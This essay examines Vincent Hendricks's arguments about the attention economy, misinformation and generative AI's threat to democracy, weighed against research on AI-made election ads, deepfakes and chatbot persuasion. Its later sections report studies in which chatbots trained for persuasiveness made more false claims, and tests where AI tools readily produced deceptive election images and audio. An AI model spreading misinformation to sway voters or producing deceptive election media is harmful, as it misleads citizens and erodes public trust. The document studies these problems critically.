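# Vincent F. Hendricks on AI-generated misinformation and democracy

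## Who is Vincent Hendricks, and what did "Reality Lost" argue?

Vincent F. Hendricks (born 1970) is a Danish philosopher who studies how groups of people come to share false or trivial beliefs, and how this affects democracy. Since 2009 he has been professor of formal philosophy, which applies logic and mathematics to philosophical questions, at the University of Copenhagen. He began with the theory of knowledge, asking under what conditions an inquirer's beliefs settle on the truth. From 2005 to 2015 he was editor-in-chief of *Synthese*, a journal for the theory of knowledge and the philosophy of science. In March 2015 the Carlsberg Foundation awarded him 14.5 million kroner, about €1.92 million, for a Center for Information and Bubble Studies, according to the University of Copenhagen's *Center for Information and Bubble Studies is growing* (2015). In economics, a bubble forms when traders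 push the price of an asset far above its worth, and Hendricks wanted to apply that idea to opinions, "likes" and political programs. The grant was for five years, as the University Post's *New centre to study likes, retweets and upvotes* reported when the center opened. He still holds the title of director, according to a University of Copenhagen listing from May 2026 and the Stockholm Chamber of Commerce's *Vincent F. Hendricks*, a speaker page for a conference that year.

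*Reality Lost* (Hendricks and Vestergaard, 2019) sets out the account of misinformation behind Hendricks's later remarks on artificial intelligence (AI), including a March 2026 essay he wrote in Danish with Mikkel Møller-Sørensen. Mads Vestergaard was then a doctoral fellow at the center. The book is a translation of their 2017 Danish book *Fake News*, and many of its cases come from Donald Trump's rise and the Brexit referendum. Hendricks and Vestergaard accept that foreign powers and other villains spread falsehoods on purpose, but they think anyone who looks only for villains will miss the conditions that make spreading falsehoods worthwhile.

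### Attention as a market

The argument of "Reality Lost" begins with the scarcity of attention. In 1971 the economist Herbert Simon observed that information consumes the attention of the people who receive it, so a world rich in information will be short of attention. Hendricks and Vestergaard note that users were uploading 400 hours of video to YouTube every minute, and that someone who read a book a day would need 145 years to finish the free titles at Project Gutenberg, an online library. Attention is also an unusual asset because everyone gets roughly the same amount each day, nobody can save it for later, and attention given to one thing is unavailable for anything else.

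The attention economy is a market in which firms capture people's limited attention and turn it into money, data or influence. Attention is valuable because sellers and candidates need it to persuade anyone. The legal scholar Tim Wu calls the firms that gather and resell it attention merchants. An early one was Benjamin Day, who launched the *New York Sun* in 1833 at one cent, when established papers cost six. He lost money on every copy, but his business was selling his readers' attention to advertisers. He attracted those readers with crime reports and, in 1835, a series about bat people living on the Moon. Google and Facebook run much the same business, except that they also record what their users do and use those records to target advertising.

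Advertisers pay for clicks whether or not a story is true, and false stories are cheap to make. Hendricks and Vestergaard describe "Boris", from the Macedonian town of Veles, who earned about $16,000 between August and November 2016 from two websites of fake pro-Trump news, when the average monthly wage in Macedonia was $371. He did not care who won the election. The rewards are also very uneven. Online attention follows a power law, so a few stories and people get most of it and everyone else competes for the rest.

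News organizations sell in the same market. Hendricks and Vestergaard argue that journalistic ideals, commercial interest and the technical demands of the medium all influence which stories editors choose. They use the 2016 US election as an example of commercial interest prevailing. Most established newspapers and broadcasters opposed Trump, and two staunchly Republican papers recommended a Democrat for the first time in their history. Established outlets still gave Trump most of the coverage because his campaign drew an audience. Leslie Moonves, the head of the broadcaster CBS, said in February 2016 that the race "may not be good for America, but it's damn good for CBS", a remark he later called a joke. This account of editors' behavior is persuasive, but it doesn't establish how many votes the coverage gained Trump, because that can't be determined by counting how often television mentioned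 each candidate.

### Political bubbles

Politicians can exploit this market for attention much as traders exploit a rising share price. Hendricks and Vestergaard adapt the economist's definition of a bubble by replacing the asset with a news item, the price with the amount of attention, and the asset's fundamental value with political substance, meaning the item's bearing on a real problem in society and on the chances of solving it. A political bubble is then a situation in which a political item gets media attention "far exceeding what the political substance justifies". They also borrow John Maynard Keynes's distinction between investing, which is estimating what an asset will yield over its life, and speculating, which is guessing the psychology of the market. They apply it to politicians, who invest when they work out what a law would do and speculate when they propose it for the signal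 it sends.

Their clearest example is Denmark's "jewelry law" of early 2016, which allowed the police to confiscate refugees' valuables and made headlines around the world. The police used the power four times in the first year. The same package of laws made some refugees wait up to three years before they could apply to bring their families to Denmark, but that part drew little notice.

The analogy has a weakness, though, because attention and substance have no common unit. An analyst can at least try to compare a share's price with the dividends it will pay, since both are sums of money. Hendricks and Vestergaard concede that parties rank problems differently, but reply that almost everyone still counts unemployment, immigration and crime as problems. That is enough for the jewelry law, where anyone can count the confiscations. It helps much less when people dispute how important an issue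 is, because one side may see a bubble where the other sees a neglected scandal.

### Lies, bullshit and fake news

Speculators in attention have no particular need of the truth, and Hendricks and Vestergaard distinguish several ways of departing from it. They first separate the uninformed, who may hold no belief about the facts, from the misinformed, who hold false beliefs. Misinformation is false or misleading information, which people often pass on in good faith. If someone means to mislead, it is disinformation. For example, if the Bush administration believed in 2003 that Saddam Hussein had working weapons of mass destruction, it misinformed the public; if it knew that he had none, it was spreading disinformation. Whatever the administration believed, 41 percent of Americans in a 2015 poll still wrongly thought that active weapons had been found.

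People can mislead without saying anything false. A reporter covering unemployment can interview a jobless person who has sent dozens of applications, or an employer who cannot find staff. Both interviews may be accurate, but each suggests a different culprit. Hendricks and Vestergaard rank information on a scale with verified facts at the top. They place this kind of framing in the middle, along with exaggeration, omission, the selective use of facts, and rumor.

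Lies rank lower. A liar deliberately misrepresents the facts to make someone believe something false, and so has to keep track of what is true. Hendricks and Vestergaard take the term "bullshit" from the philosopher Harry Frankfurt. A bullshitter hides their purpose and doesn't care whether what they say is true. A minister who avoids an awkward question by reciting correct but irrelevant figures is bullshitting without lying. Like Frankfurt, they think bullshit is more dangerous than lying, because enough of it erodes the distinction between true and false that even liars depend on.

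"Reality Lost" places fake news at the bottom of the scale and defines it as material that imitates journalism for the sake of amusement, web traffic, sales or political power. Because the pretense is what defines it, an advertisement made to look like a news report, and not labeled as advertising, is fake news even if every sentence in it is correct. Boris's websites are fake news, and they also count as bullshit because his income didn't depend on whether anybody believed them.

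### The post-factual state

Hendricks and Vestergaard argue that good information would drive out bad in open competition, as the theory of the marketplace of ideas holds, only if people were rational, and they describe the psychology that gets in the way. People prefer sources that agree with them and find reasons to dismiss facts that do not. Stories that make readers angry or afraid spread further than stories that make them sad. Even a rumor that everyone accepts as false can leave a "belief echo", a lasting harm to its target's reputation. Fact-checkers can therefore repair only some of the damage, and in a September 2016 survey only 29 percent of American voters trusted them.

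*Reality Lost* defines a democracy as post-factual when "politically opportune but factually misleading narratives" are the basis of its debates, decisions and laws. Hendricks and Vestergaard treat post-factual democracy as what the sociologist Max Weber called an ideal type, a deliberately pure case that helps an observer see which way a real society is moving. They do not claim that any country has reached that state. They think no better of its opposite, "factual democracy", in which experts settle questions of value as though they were technical. They think the European Union did this when it pressed austerity on Greece and Italy. In a healthy democracy, in their view, scientists, courts and journalists establish the facts, while citizens and politicians debate what to do about them. When this division of labor breaks down, voters can no longer hold a government to account, because they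 neither share a record of what it did nor trust anyone to supply one.

The rumor that Barack Obama was born outside the United States went through almost every stage of this process. It grew from little more than his Kenyan father and his middle name, Hussein. Trump promoted it for years, and commercial news media covered it because a celebrity questioning a president's birthplace was good entertainment. By the time Obama produced his birth certificate in 2011, the rumor had no substance left, but it kept getting attention as doubters claimed the certificate was forged. In a 2015 poll, 19 percent of Americans found it totally or partly true that Obama was not a legitimate citizen. When Trump dropped the claim in September 2016, he said Hillary Clinton's campaign had started it and presented his retreat as a favor to the country. Hendricks and Vestergaard regard his promotion of the rumor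 as virtually his entrance into American politics.

The rumor never produced a law, so it illustrates post-factual debate better than post-factual government. The dispute over the crowd at Trump's inauguration in January 2017 is a closer example of the latter, because the White House was the source. Trump said that the crowd had stretched back to the Washington Monument. Photographs showed otherwise, and the city's transport authorities recorded about 571,000 trips, compared with 1.1 million around Obama's first inauguration. His adviser Kellyanne Conway defended the White House version as "alternative facts". Researchers then showed people photographs of both crowds, and 15 percent of Trump's supporters picked the visibly thinner one as the larger. Hendricks and Vestergaard acknowledge that some of them may have lied out of loyalty, in which case the figure measures partisanship better than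 belief.

The book's own cases show that the attention market cannot be the whole explanation. Germans used the same platforms during their 2017 election, and invented stories about Angela Merkel circulated widely, including a photograph of her with women in a Turkish refugee camp, relabeled as a meeting with Muslim child brides. Yet Hendricks and Vestergaard judge that Germany got off fairly lightly. In Kenya, which voted the same year, 90 percent of the respondents in one survey had seen or heard false reports. Hendricks and Vestergaard cite a six-country study that linked stronger public service media to a more varied online news agenda, but they do not use it to explain why the two elections differed.

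### Deepfakes and automation in the book

*Reality Lost* has only one sentence on deepfakes, which are realistic video, audio or images made or altered with AI to show things that did not happen. That sentence, in a passage on how easy it is to manipulate pictures with software, is a prediction that fake video and audio will become ever more lifelike.

*Reality Lost* has somewhat more on bots, programs that pose as human users and spread messages automatically. Hendricks and Vestergaard cite an estimate that about 15 percent of Twitter accounts were bots, and a December 2017 audit that classed 43 percent of Trump's followers as fake. They worry that bots make stories look more popular than they are. People treat popularity as evidence, so a story that seems to have many readers gains believers, who then pass it on. Hendricks had examined such cascades in an earlier book, *Infostorms*, with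 Pelle Guldborg Hansen.

AI itself appears in the epilogue, as a tool for analyzing people. Hendricks and Vestergaard describe Chinese plans to have AI compute a "social credit" score for every citizen from purchases, travel and online behavior. They fear that Western companies, by predicting what people will do, will gain a similar power to steer them. Their example is the consultancy Cambridge Analytica, which advertised its ability to fit political messages to personality. A fearful voter would see gun rights presented as insurance against burglars, while a traditional voter would see them presented as something a father hands down to his son. Machines in the book rate people, target them and amplify content, but humans write all the false stories. The book appeared in 2018, four years before ChatGPT.

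### "The Ministry of Truth" and who owns public space

*Reality Lost* treats the platforms mostly as businesses that sell attention. In *The Ministry of Truth* (2022), written with the digital media expert Camilla Mehlsen, Hendricks turned to the power the platforms had gained from this business. Shortly before publication, the two explained the book to Ethan Zuckerman, host of the podcast Reimagining the Internet, in the episode *The Attention Economy with Vincent F. Hendricks and Camilla Mehlsen*. The core economic argument is the same as in *Reality Lost*: information captures attention, attention produces engagement, engagement brings traffic, and traffic yields data that a company can package and sell to advertisers.

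The addition concerns public space, where citizens meet and contest opinions. Much of it is now privately owned, and Hendricks argued that this extends to the cables. Technology companies had begun to lay their own fiber-optic lines under the Atlantic, including one that he said comes ashore in Denmark. He was vague about which companies had paid for it, but his argument does not depend on that. Firms that already controlled online traffic, how it was directed and the advertising alongside it were now buying the infrastructure too. The Danish state owns the country's roads so that everyone has equal access to them, whereas a private owner of public space answers to shareholders and advertisers.

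Zuckerman objected that newspapers and television had given little room to women, people of color, queer people and migrants, and that social media had let many more of them be heard. Hendricks did not dispute this. He replied that the present business model is only one of several possible ones, then discussed regulation and friction, meaning design that slows users down. Mehlsen had already granted that anyone can speak online, but she objected that a few people receive nearly all the attention, under rules that a handful of owners can rewrite at will. For example, Mark Zuckerberg once allowed Holocaust denial on Facebook and later changed his mind.

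Elon Musk was trying to buy Twitter at the time and had said that he would let Trump back on. Hendricks accepted the case for that, since Trump had held elected office and should not be shut out of public space. But Musk also wanted Twitter to close an account that tracked his private jet. Hendricks pointed out that even a champion of the free marketplace of ideas wanted some limits on speech. Mehlsen answered that no single owner should set them.

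## What does Hendricks say generative AI changes?

Hendricks's fullest statement on generative AI, meaning systems that produce new text, images, sound or video on request, dates from March 2026. It fills about two pages of "Kan demokratiet overleve tech og AI?" ("Can democracy survive tech and AI?"), an essay he wrote with Møller-Sørensen, a philosophy graduate studying at Copenhagen Business School. The essay is the last chapter of *Olie og vand* ("Oil and water", 2026), an e-book in which the Danish political magazine RÆSON collected six pieces. Hendricks wrote four of them with Møller-Sørensen and two alone. The book's title is their image for how badly the technology industry's ambitions mix with liberal democracy. English quotations from the book are unofficial translations.

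The essay starts from the private ownership of public space. Hendricks and Møller-Sørensen adapt President Eisenhower's warning about a "military-industrial complex" and call the alliance of large US technology firms and political power the tech-industrial complex. They compare its infrastructure to a ball of yarn that winds public debate together with payments, banking, health care, water supply and defense. They see AI as the latest result of "move fast and break things", Facebook's old motto, and put the industry's spending on it in 2026 alone at about the size of Sweden's economy. They grant in half a sentence that AI has considerable potential for producing knowledge, raising efficiency and innovating, but they do not consider whether it might also help democracy, for example by explaining a bill to the people it will affect.

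### Messages made for one voter

Hendricks and Møller-Sørensen first claim that AI can strengthen and automate the manipulation of public opinion. With language models and deepfakes, a sender can mass-produce political messages and aim them at individual voters more precisely than before. They expect this to further strain the shared conversation that democracy depends on, and to risk undermining trust in the media and political institutions.

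They leave out the steps in between, but these are fairly easy to supply. When a party puts up a poster, its opponents will read it too. If the party instead sends every voter a different message, opponents can't answer what they haven't seen, and voters no longer have a common text to argue about. Trust also suffers because once people know that convincing fakes exist, they have a reason to doubt genuine recordings, and a politician caught on tape can claim the recording is fake.

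A Danish case from spring 2024, which Hendricks and Møller-Sørensen do not use, illustrates the worry about trust. The far-right Danish People's Party released an AI-generated spoof video in which Prime Minister Mette Frederiksen appeared to announce that Easter, Christmas and Ascension Day would no longer be public holidays. Jakob Engel-Schmidt of the Moderate Party still warned of a slippery slope toward politics in which people might dispute the truth of every political message and newspaper article, according to The Local's *How AI deep fakes are bringing new tensions to Danish politics* (2024). The case doesn't illustrate tailoring, because the Danish People's Party made one video for everybody. Such videos were also still rare. Denmark's digital ministry (Digitaliseringsministeriet) found five political deepfakes in that year's European election campaign, according to its *AI kloner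 og falske valgplakater*.

Hendricks and Møller-Sørensen present the claim as a possibility and cite no case or study to support it. Many people share the worry. *Don't Panic Yet*, an assessment of the evidence on generative AI and elections, cites a survey of eight countries in which 84 percent of respondents were concerned about the use of AI to create fake content. Hendricks is more distinctive in connecting these fakes to the companies that own public space.

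The RÆSON essay discusses AI only as a tool for producing messages that someone else sends. It does not cover conversations with chatbots, such as when a voter asks one which party to choose or argues with it for half an hour. This omission matters because a private conversation does not have to compete with other items in a feed, and the company that trained the chatbot has shaped its answers. Hendricks's argument about private owners of public space seems to apply fairly strongly to chatbots, but he has not yet extended it to them.

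### Who controls AI

Hendricks and Møller-Sørensen are at least as worried about the firms that build AI as about the people who might misuse it. A few companies develop the most advanced systems and therefore control them. The two writers argue that democratic control weakens when these companies also hold enormous amounts of data and the algorithms that make decisions with it. If opaque algorithms run central functions of society, citizens can't see how those functions work or do much to influence them.

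This worry is in tension with the first one. If a few firms control advanced AI, they can program it to refuse to write propaganda and can cut off customers who keep asking. If anyone can download a capable model and run it at home, propagandists face fewer restrictions, but the firms have less control. Hendricks and Møller-Sørensen do not discuss this tension. Their best reply is probably that a propagandist running a model at home still needs readers, and has to find them on platforms that the same few firms own.

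Control also extends to the people whose data the companies hold. The essay lists facial recognition, data analysis and predictive policing, in which police try to forecast crimes. Authoritarian governments can use these tools to map and restrict what people do. Democratic governments may be tempted to use them in the name of security, gradually eroding privacy and legal protections. Hendricks and Møller-Sørensen cite Nick Hækkerup, Denmark's justice minister in 2019, who argued that a society that destroys safety destroys freedom, and that freedom therefore rises with surveillance. They call the argument rabid but don't say where it fails. The conclusion follows only if surveillance adds more freedom by making people safer than it takes away by watching them.

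In their piece on the 2024 US election, the two had gone further and said that freedom and surveillance are incompatible concepts. The 2026 version, in which each new measure reduces privacy a little, is easier to defend because it doesn't commit them to opposing every camera on a railway platform.

### "All data is credit information"

Hendricks and Møller-Sørensen expect AI to become, almost unnoticed, the preferred way to rate people. Their slogan is "al data er kreditinformation" ("all data is credit information"). A bank's credit score estimates whether a customer will repay a loan, but they use "credit" much more broadly, for a person's estimated worth as a voter, patient or insurance customer, based on their sex, race, religion, social class and other markers. In a February 2026 piece in the same book, Hendricks extended the list to people's worth as romantic partners, employees, hobbyists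 and users of Ønskeskyen, a service for sharing wish lists. On this view, a knitting pattern posted online is as much a part of a person's record as a political opinion.

Taken literally, the slogan is too strong, because plenty of data predicts nothing about anyone, and a rating based on it would be wrong. It better describes companies' incentives. If storage is cheap and a company can't tell in advance which details will be useful, it will keep them all. A worthless prediction can also harm someone as much as an accurate one if it gets their insurance application rejected.

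In the February piece, Hendricks explains why he thinks this bears on democracy. He proposes that democracy and autocracy differ in the "price of blood", meaning how much a state will spend to protect each person's life and autonomy. Following Immanuel Kant, he holds that a democracy must treat people as ends in themselves and never merely as means, which requires expensive courts, checks on power and a free press. For technology companies, the corresponding price is that of data and users. Companies prefer to keep this price low because moderating content and protecting privacy cost money.

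*Reality Lost* described Chinese plans for a social credit score. In the 2026 essay, Hendricks says that AI could help build such systems in liberal democracies too, because the business model of the attention economy has no political color ("ingen politisk farve"). People of any ideology can use it, "from Stalinism to liberalism". He had made the same point in February, citing *Reality Lost* and using TikTok as his example. The United States passed a law requiring the app's Chinese owner, ByteDance, to sell its American business or face a ban. Under a December 2025 deal, a group of investors including Oracle took about 45 percent of a new US company. Larry Ellison, an ally of Trump, owns roughly 40 percent of Oracle. ByteDance kept a stake of under 20 percent, along with the algorithm's underlying architecture. Hendricks reports the critics' view that the app is still a surveillance tool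 and has only changed hands, and he finds the resulting structure quite comparable to Chinese ones.

The comparison holds for the machinery but less well for the political setting. An American user can sue the company, read hostile newspaper reports about it, and vote against the president who approved the deal. Hendricks's own "price of blood" depends on such differences. His phrase "no political color" describes a business that can serve any government, and doesn't mean that the owners are neutral. The book's preface describes the technology industry as siding openly with Trump, and an earlier chapter compares Mark Zuckerberg to a chameleon that turns Democratic blue or Republican red as business requires.

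Their last worry is that when algorithms make political or administrative decisions, or help officials make them, it can become unclear who answers for errors and bias. The essay gives no example, but one would be a town council that stops a family's benefits because a program has flagged them for fraud. The caseworker trusted the program, the supplier says the program only offered advice, and the council says it followed the rules. *Reality Lost* warned that voters would lose the shared record of facts they need to hold a government to account. In this example, they might have an accurate record of the decision and still be unable to tell who was responsible for it.

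### How his emphasis has changed

Before ChatGPT appeared in November 2022, Hendricks wrote mostly about why falsehoods spread and who profits from them. In *Attention Economics and Fake News*, a ceremonial lecture at the University of Copenhagen, Hendricks (2017) described information as a market that sells both sound and defective products. By the 2022 podcast with Ethan Zuckerman, he and Mehlsen were asking who owned that market.

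His comments on AI since then are scattered. In April 2023 the Danish professional magazine *Djøfbladet* ran a piece on his view that the truth doesn't go viral ("Sandheden går ikke viralt"). He and Møller-Sørensen still relied on it in September 2025, when they wrote that truth is gray and dull and therefore withers in an attention economy. In 2024 RÆSON published his article on AI, whose title credited Generation Z with a good idea for living with it. He later cited that article for one of his favorite phrases, that technology companies deal with "users, formerly known as citizens".

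AI plays a small part in the earlier chapters of the RÆSON book. In the piece on the 2024 election, it is a tool for analyzing people, as it was in *Reality Lost*. Hendricks and Møller-Sørensen mention Palantir, which sells AI for data analysis and whose products help connect police and intelligence databases. The misinformation they describe in that campaign came from a person, Elon Musk, whose X account posted false stories in Trump's favor that appeared on users' screens more than two billion times. Machines write the messages only in the March 2026 essay.

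The villains have also changed. *Reality Lost* warned against looking only for villains, and its typical figure was Boris of Veles. The later pieces repeatedly name Musk, Zuckerberg, Jeff Bezos and Peter Thiel. Hendricks still says the problem is structural, which is compatible with focusing on these men if the structure has given so few people that much power. But the two views would call for different remedies, because replacing an owner leaves the business model in place.

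### Cheaper messages, the same number of hours

AI removes a labor cost that limited the older market. Boris's fake news was cheap, but somebody still had to write or copy it, and a consultancy like Cambridge Analytica needed people to write each version of a message. A language model can write a version for every voter on the list. But people still have the same number of hours in a day, and the platforms still earn their money by selling attention. In a March 2025 piece, Hendricks and Møller-Sørensen called the attention economy a zero-sum game, in which news media that choose to cover one announcement must drop another.

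Hendricks has not said so, but this framework implies that the supply of false stories can increase greatly without a great increase in belief. Take a hypothetical town of 100,000 voters, each of whom looks at 30 political items a day for one minute each. That makes 3 million viewings a day, or 50,000 hours of attention. Someone publishes a false story that the mayor secretly plans to close the hospital. It reaches 20,000 voters, and 5 percent of them, or 1,000, believe it. The next time, the sender uses AI to write 1,000 versions for different groups, such as parents, pensioners and nurses.

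| Invented case | Voters reached | Share who believe it | Believers |
|---|---|---|---|
| One version | 20,000 | 5% | 1,000 |
| 1,000 versions, tailoring has no effect | 20,000 | 5% | 1,000 |
| 1,000 versions, tailoring doubles persuasion | 20,000 | 10% | 2,000 |
| 1,000 versions, tailoring doubles persuasion and reach | 40,000 | 10% | 4,000 |

The number of believers is the number of voters reached multiplied by the share persuaded, so adding versions doesn't directly increase it. If the new versions only split the same readers, each reaches 20 people on average and the total doesn't change. In the case most favorable to the sender, 1,000 times as many versions produce four times as many believers. Larger effects are possible, but only if the sender reaches more voters or persuades a larger share of them.

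Mass production might well increase reach. Online attention is very uneven, so a sender with 1,000 versions has 1,000 chances of a hit and can drop the failures. But a version that takes off will mostly reach people it wasn't tailored for. Musk's two billion displays came from an enormous following on a platform he owned, and he didn't need a separate message for each reader.

The same example shows how the platform gains when writing becomes cheap. Suppose a human writer charges €40 per version, or €40,000 for 1,000 versions, while a language model produces them all for €20. The platform charges €200 either way to show the story to 20,000 people, so its share of the sender's budget rises from about half a percent to about 90 percent. When anyone can make messages for almost nothing, the power to decide who sees them matters more. This supports Hendricks's emphasis on ownership better than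 it supports his fear of mass persuasion.

The arithmetic doesn't weaken his concern for shared debate either. If the 1,000 versions have equal audiences, two neighbors who have both seen the story have only about a one-in-a-thousand chance of having seen the same version. The mayor can deny the plan to close the hospital but can't easily answer 1,000 different reasons for believing in it. Even if everyone accepts the denial, the story may leave a belief echo.

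Some senders don't want to be believed. Hendricks and Møller-Sørensen quote Steve Bannon, Trump's former adviser, who advised people to "flood the zone with shit" until the media could no longer keep up. "This is not about persuasion", Bannon said. "This is about disorientation." By that standard, even if nobody believed the 1,000 versions, they would succeed if they kept the town's few reporters busy all week while the council passed its budget.

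## Does the evidence support his warning about AI and public opinion?

The main research on AI and elections bears on three claims in Hendricks's warning: that AI increases the volume of manipulation, that aiming messages at individuals makes them more persuasive, and that trust suffers as a result. The researchers were not testing his writings, however, and much of their work concerns American voters. One of the three claims could be true without the others. For example, a country could be full of fakes that persuade nobody but still leave people unsure whether genuine videos are real.

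### The volume of manipulation

In *Don't Panic Yet*, published in July 2025, the researchers Felix Simon and Sacha Altay argue that commentators overestimated AI's effect on the 2024 elections. They expect that even if people used AI only to produce falsehoods, most of these would fail to find an audience, because voters already see more campaign material than they can take in. Hendricks also starts from the scarcity of attention but reaches a more pessimistic conclusion.

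People who do see a message are hard to persuade. Simon and Altay cite Joshua Kalla and David Broockman, who combined 40 field experiments in 2017 and estimated that campaign contact and advertising had, on average, no effect on whom Americans chose in general elections. In a later experiment, researchers showed 1.7 million persuadable voters an average of 754 political ads each over eight months and detected only small changes in turnout. Simon and Altay think that voters' party loyalties, often formed early in life, and their ties to social groups usually outweigh anything AI produces.

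They also argue that most people get their political news from a few familiar sources they trust, and that these sources would lose their audience if a competitor caught them using AI to mislead. People who consume a lot of false stories tend to seek them out, and plenty were already online before ChatGPT. On this view, a language model would have saved Boris of Veles some writing time but wouldn't have brought him many more readers.

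These general reasons carry more weight than the record of 2024, when campaigns hardly used the technology. The Wesleyan Media Project, which tracks American political advertising, found less than $50,000 of spending on AI-generated ads in that cycle. The midterm elections of November 3, 2026 are a better test. By May 2026 the group had found about $20 million of spending on 33 ads made or enhanced with AI. By September it had found almost $80 million spent on 164 ads, according to its *At Least $80 Million Spent on AI Ads This Cycle* (2026). *Political campaigns have poured $137 million on AI-made ads* (Rogelberg, 2026) reported $137 million spent on 220 ads by October 11. After the election, *Political campaigns spent $187 million promoting AI-generated ads in the 2026 midterms* (Deck, 2026) put the spending at more than 3,000 times the 2024 figure.

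These totals measure the use of AI, which isn't always deceptive. An ad with an AI-generated handshake in place of stock footage counts the same as a deepfake. The researchers find ads through press reports, disclaimers and their own viewing, so they miss any AI that nobody notices, and they call their totals an undercount. They also don't count posts that people share for free.

According to the October figures, sponsors spent an estimated average of more than $600,000 to get each ad seen. In their paid advertising, at least, campaigns made a fairly small number of ads and paid a great deal to show them, rather than making thousands of cheap versions, as one would expect if attention is scarcer than content.

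Some of the ads were plainly deceptive. In the Texas Senate race, the Republican Ken Paxton ran an ad in which an AI-generated version of his Democratic opponent, James Talarico, wrote in a Bible with a crayon and gave a speech about God and gender that the real Talarico never gave. An earlier ad from the Republican Party's Senate campaign committee is harder to classify. Its fake Talarico recited social media posts that the real one had written years before and added "So true", a comment the committee invented, but the video was labeled "AI-generated", according to The Express Tribune's *AI deepfakes blur reality in 2026 US midterm campaigns* (2026).

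Republican campaigns and groups accounted for 88 percent of the spending up to October 11, and the party then suffered heavy losses. Talarico, one of the most deepfaked candidates of the year, won his seat. Javaid (2026) reports that AI-generated political ads didn't sway voters. The results fit that conclusion but can't establish it, because nobody knows how Talarico would have done if his opponents hadn't deepfaked him.

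In 2025, Andrew Cuomo briefly posted a deepfake ad attacking Zohran Mamdani, who still won the New York mayoral election, according to Route Fifty's *AI's elections impact likely to grow next year, report warns* (2025). In Ireland that year, a fake news bulletin showed the presidential candidate Catherine Connolly withdrawing days before the vote, but she still won easily. However, people noticed and denounced these fakes, and a successful one might never come to light.

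Covert operations are a harder case for Simon and Altay. In October 2026 OpenAI reported that it had stopped Iranian operatives who were trying to place almost 100 false stories, under the names of seven invented reporters, in small and medium-sized outlets around the world. *LLMs Are Still Making Election Deepfakes Just Days Before the US Midterms* (Ahmed, 2026) quotes a researcher who said the operatives had used ChatGPT to write copy good enough for legitimate outlets to publish. If trusted outlets protect readers, an operation that gets its stories into those outlets bypasses that protection, although it still has to persuade the readers.

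Ahmed and colleagues at the Brennan Center for Justice, an American policy institute, also tested popular AI tools between February and August 2026. All six chatbots rejected false claims about rigged elections, even under pressure. But every tool they asked to make deceptive election images, video or audio produced convincing fakes. When they repeated the image tests in October, ChatGPT had switched to cartoons, while two other companies' models had become easier to misuse. This supports Hendricks's concern about who controls AI, since the supply of fakes depends partly on what a few companies allow.

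A larger supply can also help a sender get past a platform's moderators. According to Xinhua's *How AI muddies the waters ahead of U.S. midterm elections?* (2026), former Facebook employee and whistleblower Frances Haugen pointed out that people can keep altering a post slightly until some versions get through.

Hendricks is therefore right that AI increases the volume of manipulation, at least in American campaigns, but there is no good evidence that the increase has decided an election. The American totals are also a poor guide to Denmark, where political deepfakes were still rare in 2024.

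### Messages aimed at individuals

Hendricks and Møller-Sørensen expect AI to make manipulation more precise. *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, 2025) investigates how much precision matters. It reports three experiments with 76,977 participants, in which 19 language models argued about 707 political issues.

Some of the models were given extra training to make them persuasive. This post-training, which developers add after a model has learned to produce language, raised persuasiveness by as much as 51 percent. Prompting, or giving a model instructions before a conversation, raised it by as much as 27 percent. These gains are relative, so if a plain chatbot moved opinions by 10 points on a 100-point scale, the best post-training would raise that to about 15 points and the best prompt to just under 13. Hackenburg and colleagues conclude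 that both methods are likely to matter more than personalization (fitting the argument to the individual) or using a larger model.

The most persuasive chatbots were the ones that gave people the most information, and also the most misinformation, according to Science News' *Chatbots spewing facts, and falsehoods, can sway voters*. Hackenburg and colleagues checked 466,769 claims the models had made and found that the methods that made a model more persuasive also made it less accurate. David Rand, who worked on the study, doesn't think lies are more compelling than the truth. A likelier explanation is that a model pushed to produce many factual claims runs out of true ones.

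The early evidence available to Simon and Altay was more reassuring. They thought language models persuade mainly by supplying facts, and cited an experiment in which a chatbot weakened people's belief in false conspiracy theories but not in a real conspiracy, the CIA's MK Ultra program. They did warn that a model could cherry-pick facts for a dubious cause. The newer results suggest that a long series of claims can persuade even when more of them are wrong.

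Rand also worked on a study of real elections, *Persuading voters using human–artificial intelligence dialogues* (Lin, Czarnek and colleagues, 2025). The researchers randomly assigned people to talk with a chatbot that argued for one of the two leading candidates in the 2024 American presidential election, the 2025 Canadian federal election or the 2025 Polish presidential election. The conversations lasted only three to five rounds, but they shifted preferences more than video ads typically do. Pro-Trump chatbots drew Harris voters toward Trump, and pro-Harris chatbots did the reverse. About a third of the effect remained more than a month later. Rand told Scientific American that the results from both studies go against the usual view that it is extremely hard to change people's minds about politics.

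*Don't Panic Yet* said that AI was not necessarily more persuasive than the best existing messages. But a year later, *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (2026) described experiments that compared AI with ordinary people, the winners of a persuasion tournament, and elite debaters, including four world champions. The AI was more persuasive than the experts.

All of these results depend on people having the conversation. Participants in such experiments are typically paid to read and reply, whereas someone looking at a feed can scroll past. Suppose a chatbot changes the minds of 5 percent of the people who talk to it. In an experiment with 1,000 participants, it persuades 50. If a campaign invites 1,000 people to chat and 20 accept, the chatbot persuades one. Those 20 may also differ from the rest, perhaps because they already like the candidate. On the other hand, Lin's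 participants knew that the AI would try to persuade them (Nature Asia, 2025). Voters who don't expect persuasion may be less on guard, so Lin's result could understate the effect on them.

Few Americans seem to be seeking out such conversations. In a Pew survey cited in *What We Now Know About AI and Elections* (Bode and Groome, 2026), only 8 percent of adults said they had used a chatbot for information about the 2026 election. The political scientist Jonathan Nagler found that people's political queries to chatbots were mostly for facts, such as the date of an election, and much less often for advice on which way to vote. An audit by Kevin Greene of Princeton University found that most chatbots gave accurate answers 92 to 95 percent of the time to questions about when, where and how to vote, but were less accurate in Spanish.

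Voters can also encounter AI without looking for it. Xinhua reported that about two in five respondents in a survey by the American Association of Political Consultants Foundation had received election details through an AI summary in a search engine. Consultants now advise candidates on how to influence the information voters get about them from AI systems. A campaign that succeeds can reach voters who never open a chatbot, and the search summaries they read don't have to be tailored to them.

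The evidence supports Hendricks on the persuasive power of AI but gives little support to his emphasis on precise targeting. Campaigns may have less reason than he fears to write a separate message for every voter. The shared conversation he wants to protect is still at some risk, because a chatbot's arguments vary from one conversation to the next even when nobody has tailored them. Post-training also gives the companies that build chatbots considerable influence over how persuasive those chatbots are. That fits his worry about ownership better than his worry about targeting, although anyone can also influence a chatbot's persuasiveness by writing a prompt.

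### Trust in genuine material

Walker (2026), in *AI is making it harder to trust your own eyes this election*, found that experts worried before the midterms that voters would both fall for fakes and start to doubt real material. Travis Ridout, co-director of the Wesleyan Media Project, told Rogelberg that voters may be tempted to give up and believe nothing, which makes it hard to vote based on facts. In survey data that Bode and Groome discuss, American election officials' main concerns about AI were the accuracy of its election content and its effect on public trust.

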